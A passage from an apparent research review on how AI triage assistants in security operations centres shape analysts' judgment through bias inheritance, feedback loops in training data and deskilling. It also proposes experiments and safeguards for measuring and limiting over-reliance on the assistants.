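Both the model's stronger bias and people's belief that it was an AI contributed to the drift. A triage assistant could influence analysts in the same way, since its suggestions are consistent and analysts know they come from a machine.

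People judged this influence poorly. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, with help from three algorithms. One was accurate, one guessed about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 percentage points to 2.7. Yet participants rated it as no more influential than the random one, which had not detectably biased them. Analysts could therefore honestly report that an assistant hadn't changed their judgment when it had.

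These experiments cover only one pass through the loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the model on the answers that had drifted. People judging faces after half a second also have much less information than an analyst with a calendar and a device record.

Glickman and Sharot did not determine how long the drift lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 199 people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, about half of them with help from a biased AI. After the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it kept making its mistakes, although the task was easy to do without help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings reduced this effect, but even warned participants made more errors with the AI's help than people who had worked alone throughout. Vicente and Matute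 also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

### When people know they are training an AI

Analysts may also change their decisions because they know an assistant will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

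The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants held out for fair splits more often than others, even when they would not benefit from the AI's training. They continued to do so when they played again after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train an AI.

According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, playing for $1 to $6. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool suggests that people may simply have rejected whatever felt unfair. In three later experiments, participants could have earned more by teaching an AI to accept unfair offers, but rejected them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) conclude in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* that people relied more on intuition when training the AI.

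Analysts who know that the assistant is trained on their closures might take more care. They might investigate a borderline sign-in that they would normally close, so that the assistant doesn't learn to skip the investigation. If the habit lasted, as it did in the game, knowing about the training could make analysts more careful.

But analysts who are tired of a noisy detector could close all its alerts unread, knowing the assistant will soon suggest the same to everyone. In the game, people gave up money to teach the AI fairness. Teaching an assistant to close alerts saves an analyst time now and later, so the temptation could be stronger. In either case, the stored decision would reflect what the analyst wants the assistant to do, which may differ from what they would otherwise have concluded about the alert. The game had no objectively right answer, so it can't show whether analysts' decisions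 would become more or less accurate.

### What AACT leaves out of its training data

Sophos does not train AACT on the alerts that AACT itself closed, which made up 61% of the alerts in the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues studied. If Sophos did only this, AACT would get no new human decisions on the kinds of alert it always closes, even if one of them became dangerous. But Sophos also sends analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, which provides those decisions as well as an estimate of AACT's error rate.

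Sophos's sample gives each category of alert equal weight. If AACT were about to close 9,900 alerts of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, a random sample of 200 would include only about two of the rare ones. Sophos's method would include 100 of each, so analysts would be much more likely to notice if AACT was wrong about the rare kind.

These precautions prevent what Turcotte and colleagues call a "direct feedback loop", but an indirect one can still form through the analysts. Analysts see a threat score and the reasons for it on alerts that stay in the queue, and their decisions on those alerts can still enter both the live counts and the training data. A high score may also lead analysts to investigate an alert they would otherwise have closed, which keeps later scores high and wastes time, though this is less dangerous than missing an attack.

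Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether analysts see AACT's score when they review the sampled alerts. If they do, a low score could lead them to close an alert about a real attack. The mistake would then enter the training data as a human decision.

The choice of cases to review may also affect trust. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) had people check the labels that a simulated classifier gave to 25 images. Those who saw only high-confidence labels corrected fewer of them and trusted the classifier more afterwards. People also found those images easier, so there may have been less to correct. Sophos samples alerts that AACT is confident enough to close, so reviewing them could similarly increase analysts' trust in AACT's other scores.

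AACT's method of exclusion doesn't work for an assistant that suggests verdicts for analysts to confirm. In the first month of the earlier example, discarding every decision that matched the assistant's suggestion would leave 150 investigations and no closures. The next assistant would learn to investigate everything. To avoid this, the SOC would need some decisions that analysts made without seeing a suggestion.

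### Whether analysts lose skill

Analysts can correct an assistant only if they can still recognise an attack without it. Junior analysts may never acquire that skill if they mostly confirm the assistant's suggestions, because triage is also how beginners, such as the students in Banstola and colleagues' study, learn the job.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the study, namely that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that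 affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before and after was not significant once adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' rates were 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards.

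The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The fall that Budzyń and colleagues found corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase.

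Triage requires more reasoning than spotting a polyp, and experiments on reasoning tasks have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave a random subset of 354 people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning before the last three. Those who had used it did worse on these problems and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout.

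*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports opposite results from two other experiments. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, according to Shen and Tamkin. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both experiments, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. Still, a junior analyst will probably learn more from an assistant that explains what a device record means than from one that just suggests "close".

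### When corrections improve the assistant

Good decisions also spread through the loop. Suppose an analyst investigates the Lisbon sign-in, the first alert anyone has triaged involving that IP address. Within minutes, AACT's figure for the share of the address's alerts that analysts investigated rises from 0 to 1. If the intruder then tries a colleague's account from the same address, AACT is more likely to give the new alert a high score, which helps another analyst triage it.

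People can also learn from a good assistant. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, the accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answers. An assistant trained on careful analysts' decisions could therefore help less careful analysts improve, which would make their decisions better training data.

Whether the assistant improves depends partly on how many mistakes the SOC corrects before retraining. In the third month of the earlier example, analysts investigated four attacks and missed 16. If customers reported three-quarters of the missed attacks and the SOC corrected those labels, the training data would have correct labels for 16 of the 20 attacks instead of four. At the same correction rate, the data from before the assistant arrived would have had correct labels for 19, so corrections would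 undo most of the damage in this example but not all of it.

Analysts' corrections may push an assistant mainly towards closing alerts. In the university SOC, nearly all of the analysts' changes to the Companion's verdicts were in that direction. Training the next version on those changes would make it less cautious, which would be an improvement only if the analysts had been right.

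## How to test for lost scrutiny, and which safeguards help

No published experiment appears to vary whose decisions trained a security assistant and then count the mistakes analysts miss. The closest is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, in which 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 reported emails. The trial randomly assigned them to work alone, to see an agent's verdicts and reasons on emails sorted by verdict, or to get the same sorted queue with no mention of AI. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing a verdict from the effect of the order. But all the verdicts came from the same agent, so the trial can't show whether the agent's training mattered. Only 11 of the 93 emails in the pool were malicious, or about three in a typical queue of 25, so analysts had few chances to catch a wrong "harmless" verdict.

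### An experiment that varies the training

A better test would start with about 200 analysts from several SOCs and their records from before they had any assistant. An analyst who handles 48 alerts a shift makes roughly 10,000 decisions a year, which might be enough to train an assistant on that person alone. The researchers would train one assistant on each analyst's own decisions, one on each SOC team's decisions, and one on the outcomes of staged attacks and fully investigated alerts. They would adjust the assistants until all had the same error rate, then randomly assign each analyst to one kind.

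The assistants being compared need to be equally accurate, but von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that equally accurate assistants can still affect people differently. They had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with advice from two models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. Each model gave 30 right and 30 wrong answers. People who had started with a wrong diagnosis switched to the correct advice 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the other. The triage experiment therefore needs some mistakes that are identical for every group. Otherwise, a difference in errors caught might reflect which errors each assistant made.

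Researchers can plant errors to test whether analysts still catch wrong suggestions. In the test period, each analyst would handle 750 alerts over about 16 shifts. Fifteen of those alerts would come from staged attacks, and for these the researchers would replace the suggestion with "close", whichever assistant the analyst was using. On the other alerts, each assistant would make its own suggestions, so one trained on its user's own past decisions would agree with that user unusually often without being right any more often. Because the attacks are staged, missing a planted error would not harm the SOC.

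Ten of the 15 should be copying errors and five shared errors, so the researchers must know what each analyst would have done alone. They can't ask about the same alert twice, because analysts might remember it, but they could build pairs of alerts with the same clues and different details, such as a Lisbon sign-in to a finance account and a Porto sign-in to a payroll account. The analyst triages the Lisbon alert without an assistant some weeks before the test. If she investigates it, a suggestion to close the Porto alert is a planted copying error. If she closes it, the same suggestion is a planted shared error. One decision may not reflect how she usually decides, so it would be safer to have her triage two or three alerts of each pattern alone.

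Half the analysts in each group would see suggestions labelled "your usual decision", and half would see "the model's suggestion". This would separate the effect of a familiar suggestion from the effect of believing it is one's own. Trouche and colleagues could not separate these effects by swapping arguments. The first label would be false for many analysts, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

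They would then record the planted errors each analyst caught, the evidence the analyst opened before deciding, the time taken, and the correct suggestions the analyst rejected. The alerts that analysts triaged alone would show how much evidence each of them normally opens, a comparison that Banstola and colleagues lacked in the university SOC. Analysts should get their ordinary pay and no bonus for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for correct answers made them more likely to override an AI, so a bonus could hide a loss of scrutiny.

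### What each view predicts

| View | Copying errors caught | Shared errors caught | Evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar suggestions get less scrutiny | Fewest with the self-trained assistant, and fewer still under "your usual decision" | Few in every group | Least with the self-trained assistant |
| Scrutiny holds up or improves | At least as many with the self-trained assistant as with the others | More when a self-trained assistant's suggestion carries the model's label | As much as with the others, or more |
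| Shared mistakes matter more than lost attention | About the same in every group | Few in every group, even among analysts who opened the most evidence | About the same in every group |

The team-trained assistant helps test whether familiarity lowers scrutiny because it is more familiar to some analysts than to others. If familiarity does lower scrutiny, a typical analyst should check it about as little as an assistant trained on their own decisions, while someone with unusual habits, like Sam, should check it more.

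Lost attention and shared mistakes might both matter. The researchers can't tell from the planted errors alone which does more harm, because they chose how many of each kind to plant. They would also have to investigate a large sample of the remaining alerts to find the assistants' own mistakes. If analysts missed more of the self-trained assistant's mistakes but caught planted copying errors equally well in every group, shared mistakes would be the more likely explanation.

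### How many analysts it would take

Suppose analysts catch 70% of planted copying errors with the outcome-trained assistant, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 60% with the self-trained one. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of judged errors needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

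This assumes that every judgment is independent, but ten judgments by one analyst provide less information than ten by different analysts. With *k* errors per analyst and a correlation of *r* between one analyst's results, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.1 and each analyst reviews ten errors, the total rises by a factor of 1.9 to about 671 per group, which requires about 67 analysts in each group.

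| Planted copying errors per analyst | Judged errors needed per group | Analysts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 494 | 99 |
| 10 | 671 | 67 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 51 |

Three groups of 67 would require 201 analysts, not many more than the phishing trial recruited, but each would take part for 16 shifts instead of sorting 25 emails. Using a stricter threshold to account for comparing all three pairs of groups would raise the number to about 90 per group. Detecting a fall of only five points would take about 260 per group, so an experiment with 67 or even 90 per group could easily miss a modest loss of scrutiny. Testing whether the label matters more for one kind of assistant than another would take about four times as many analysts as testing for a difference of the same size between two groups.

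### Why planted errors have to be rare

Doubling the number of planted errors from ten to 20 reduces the number of analysts needed by only about a quarter, and it may make analysts more watchful than they would be at work. People get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, a finding that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

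Noticing one failure can make people more careful for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If triage works the same way, an analyst who meets a planted error every few alerts may stay careful throughout, and the experiment would show no loss of scrutiny in any group.

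Fifteen errors in 750 alerts is one in 50, which is still much more often than a good assistant would miss an attack, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much scrutiny analysts lose in ordinary work. The researchers could check this by giving some analysts one planted error in 150 alerts and seeing whether they catch a smaller share. They should also not plant absurd errors or tell analysts about the planted ones until the end. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) sets out to test whether an AI's mistakes on easy tasks, being more surprising, put people off it more than its mistakes on hard ones.

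### Why agreement can't measure over-reliance

Counting how often analysts accept suggestions can't replace this test, because analysts who catch errors and analysts who miss them can have the same acceptance rate. In the proposed experiment, an analyst who caught every planted error and accepted everything else would agree with the assistant on 98% of alerts. An analyst who missed every planted error but rejected 15 correct suggestions would also agree on 98%, while one who accepted everything without reading would agree on 100%.

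Researchers still measure reliance on AI in ways that ignore whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. "Weight of advice", which is how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's, has the same flaw. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway on average, which would be too far if the advice was poor and not far enough if it was excellent.

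Better measures separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Von Felten and colleagues use two that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, both of which need the person's answer before and after the advice:

relative self-reliance = *K* / (*K* + *A*)

relative AI reliance = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

*K* counts the times someone kept a right answer against wrong advice, and *A* the times they abandoned it. *S* counts the times they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and *R* the times they rejected that advice. A perfect user would score 1 on both *K*/(*K* + *A*) and *S*/(*S* + *R*). In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted and accepted 110 of the 171 corrections it offered, so they scored about 0.65 and 0.64.

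These measures leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, because no one can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, this may have excluded most of the 44 decisions where physician and assistant were both wrong. For an assistant that imitates its user, the omitted cases would include most of its mistakes, so the experiment has to count shared errors separately.

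Asking analysts for an answer before they see the assistant's suggestion also changes the behaviour being measured. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer, whereas a triage assistant usually shows its suggestion straight away. Testing with pairs of similar alerts avoids this problem, because the analyst judges one alert unaided and, on a different day, the other with the assistant's suggestion.

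Even a count of how often people accept wrong suggestions needs to be compared with how often they err unaided. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. When the AI's label was wrong, the second group agreed with it 75.5% of the time. People in that group got 53.6% of such items wrong when they saw no AI label, so the AI accounts for only about 22 percentage points of the 75.5%.

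Finally, the experiment has to count correct suggestions that analysts reject, or the most distrustful analyst would come out best. The tutors in that study followed the AI's mistakes less often than the others did, but they also overrode more of its correct labels and were less accurate overall. In triage, the two mistakes have very different costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, recommend investigating whenever the chance of an attack is at least

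*F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a needless investigation and *M* the cost of a missed attack. They tested the rule only in simulation, but the reasoning is standard. If a missed intruder on a finance account costs 400 hours and an investigation takes 15 minutes, the threshold is about one in 1,600. A safeguard could cause hundreds of needless investigations for each extra attack it caught and still be worthwhile on that account. On a test account where a missed intruder costs ten hours, it would have to cause fewer than 40.

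### Safeguards, and the problem each one addresses

A SOC needs to know which problem it has before it chooses a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Lost attention | Shared mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the suggestion | Helps | Doesn't help, because the assistant then confirms the mistake | Little time saved, and people reject correct advice |
| Evidence without a verdict | Helps | Helps if it includes evidence analysts usually skip | Less help when the assistant is right |
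| A second opinion | Helps | Helps only if its errors are different | More time, and people reject correct advice |
| An assistant that argues against the user | Helps | Can help, because it challenges even answers the assistant shares | People reject correct advice |
| Blind review of a sample | Finds the damage afterwards | Helps only if reviewers look at different evidence | Staff time |
| Outcome-based training | No direct effect | Reduces them | Outcomes are scarce |

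Most of the evidence comes from members of the public doing short tasks. Only two of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used people with relevant expertise.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

If analysts must record a verdict before seeing the assistant's, they have to look at some evidence first. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance.

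In November 2026, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske published *Thinking Twice*, which reports an experiment in which 130 people solved two puzzles that tend to provoke a wrong first answer. People without help got 33.0% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8%, and those who could answer first and consult it afterwards got 66.7%. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the people who answered first sent it about twice as many prompts, so they may have done better because they consulted a reliable source more often. Consulting an unreliable source more often could have lowered their scores.

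Forcing functions have mixed results when the AI makes mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in single decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Users also tend to dislike stricter forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which these improved decisions but were less pleasant to use.

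The larger drawback is that people defend an answer once they have given it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgments of deepfakes. People kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. The AI was also right more often than wrong when it disagreed with them, so in every 100 cases people lost about 14 right answers by rejecting good advice and about three by following bad advice.

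In triage, some of those 14 would be attacks that the assistant flagged and the analyst had already decided to close. Deciding first also takes nearly as long as working without an assistant, so a SOC could limit the practice to accounts where a missed intruder would do the most damage. The SOC would also gain the unassisted decisions it needs for retraining.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can gather the calendar entry and the device record without suggesting what they mean. The best recent test comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked whether AI-written sentences were true. The researchers at Google DeepMind showed different groups different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output, then looked at the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of these.

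People who saw the assistant's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Withholding the reasoning and verdict therefore lowered accuracy by about six points when the assistant was right, but kept people from being misled when it was wrong.

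As the pool of workers got more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. By then, seeing the full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were alone. Experienced analysts might likewise gain little beyond saved time from evidence they could easily find themselves.

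In SOC work, giving analysts a structured process may matter as much as withholding the verdict. *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that leads a junior analyst through four stages: whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, what the machine normally does, and what evidence points to an attack. In a comparison involving 57 students and three alerts, those with the tool understood the attacks more accurately than those without it and took no longer. This was a qualitative assessment of beginners, but an earlier study of the same process measured decisions and found that it raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An analyst who was right 60% of the time would then be right about 80% of the time.

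A fixed list of stages is one of the few safeguards that can help prevent mistakes the analysts and the assistant share. The junior analysts in the earlier field study often skipped related alerts, and this tool prompts analysts to consider them every time.

### Second opinions

A second opinion can alert an analyst to the assistant's mistakes, but it can also contradict the assistant when the assistant is right. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. When people also saw another worker's opinion every time, they followed fewer of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its correct answers. Accuracy didn't improve, and decisions took longer. In a repeat with 516 new participants, it made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or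 another AI, and accuracy fell in two of the four versions.

Letting people ask for a second opinion worked somewhat better. Those who requested at least one followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They chose to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with. An analyst also has to suspect a mistake before asking, and won't suspect one that they and the assistant both make.

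Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, with a second person deciding only if they disagree. In a simulation that recombined existing decisions, this procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice directly. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The method's average gain came from cases where the AI was right, which made up 77% of the total. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than simply showing people the AI's advice. That weakness matters a great deal here. People working independently often made the same mistakes as the AI, and the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

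An imitation-trained assistant would make this worse. In the earlier example of two equally accurate assistants, per 1,000 alerts, about one shared mistake would go unnoticed with the outcome-trained assistant and 25 with the imitator. The imitator would also disagree with the analyst on only ten alerts, compared with about 58 for the outcome-trained assistant, so a SOC using it would spend less on tie-breakers and might think its system was working better.

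### An assistant that argues against the user

Challenging the analyst even when the assistant agrees is a more direct way to expose a mistake they share. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 140 people sorting news items into three categories. After each first answer, people saw either the AI's recommendation, its evidence for and against every option, or only its evidence against the option they had just chosen. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others.

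With the weaker AI, people who saw arguments against their choice, or evidence on every option, made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong than people who saw a recommendation. They also did better when their own first answer and the AI's were both wrong, which is the closest thing in this research to shared errors. But when people always saw arguments against their choice, they gave up correct answers or rejected correct advice, and with the weaker AI they were significantly less accurate than people who saw evidence on every option. With the stronger AI, a plain recommendation gave the best results.

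Having an assistant argue both sides seems gentler but may achieve little. Jain and colleagues tested this in one condition, where the assistant argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it wasn't. People weren't misled when the assistant's usual verdict was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the assistant.

A triage assistant that objected to every closure would almost always be wrong, since nearly all alerts are harmless. Analysts already ignore detectors that are usually wrong. The objection would have to be rare and specific, such as a one-line note that the device is unregistered, shown only on accounts where a missed intruder would do serious damage, and this design has not been tested.

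### Blind review and training on outcomes

In a blind review, a second analyst triages a sample of closed alerts without seeing the assistant's suggestion or the original decision. This is mainly useful for finding mistakes that analysts copied from the assistant. It also supplies fresh human decisions for retraining, as Sophos's sampling does for AACT. The review itself doesn't make analysts more careful, although expecting one might.

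The case for reviewing closed alerts rests more on reasoning than on trials, and random sampling would catch few mistakes. If one closure in 2,000 is wrong, a team that reviews 200 a week has less than a 10% chance of including even one wrong closure that week, and at 15 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours. That time would be more productive if the SOC added staged attacks with known answers to the queue and concentrated on valuable accounts and on patterns that analysts close by habit. To catch shared mistakes as well, the reviewer has to look beyond the usual evidence, so a reviewer from another team or a call to the employee would be more useful than a second reviewer from the same shift.

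Training on outcomes addresses the cause of the mistakes that the assistant and analysts share, but it doesn't make analysts check more. It would help mainly by making the assistant disagree with analysts when they are wrong, and Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that people who have already made up their minds would accept only about a third of those corrections.

Getting the outcomes could also make an assistant flag too much. Real attacks are so rare that developers would probably have to add many staged ones to the training data, so the assistant might learn from too many attacks. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 39 of the 46 participants mostly ignored the model that had learned from too many dengue cases, even when it was right. Yet their own first guesses also drifted towards dengue as the session went on. A SOC that trains its assistant on staged attacks would therefore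 need to correct the assistant's estimates to reflect how rare real attacks are before showing them to anyone.
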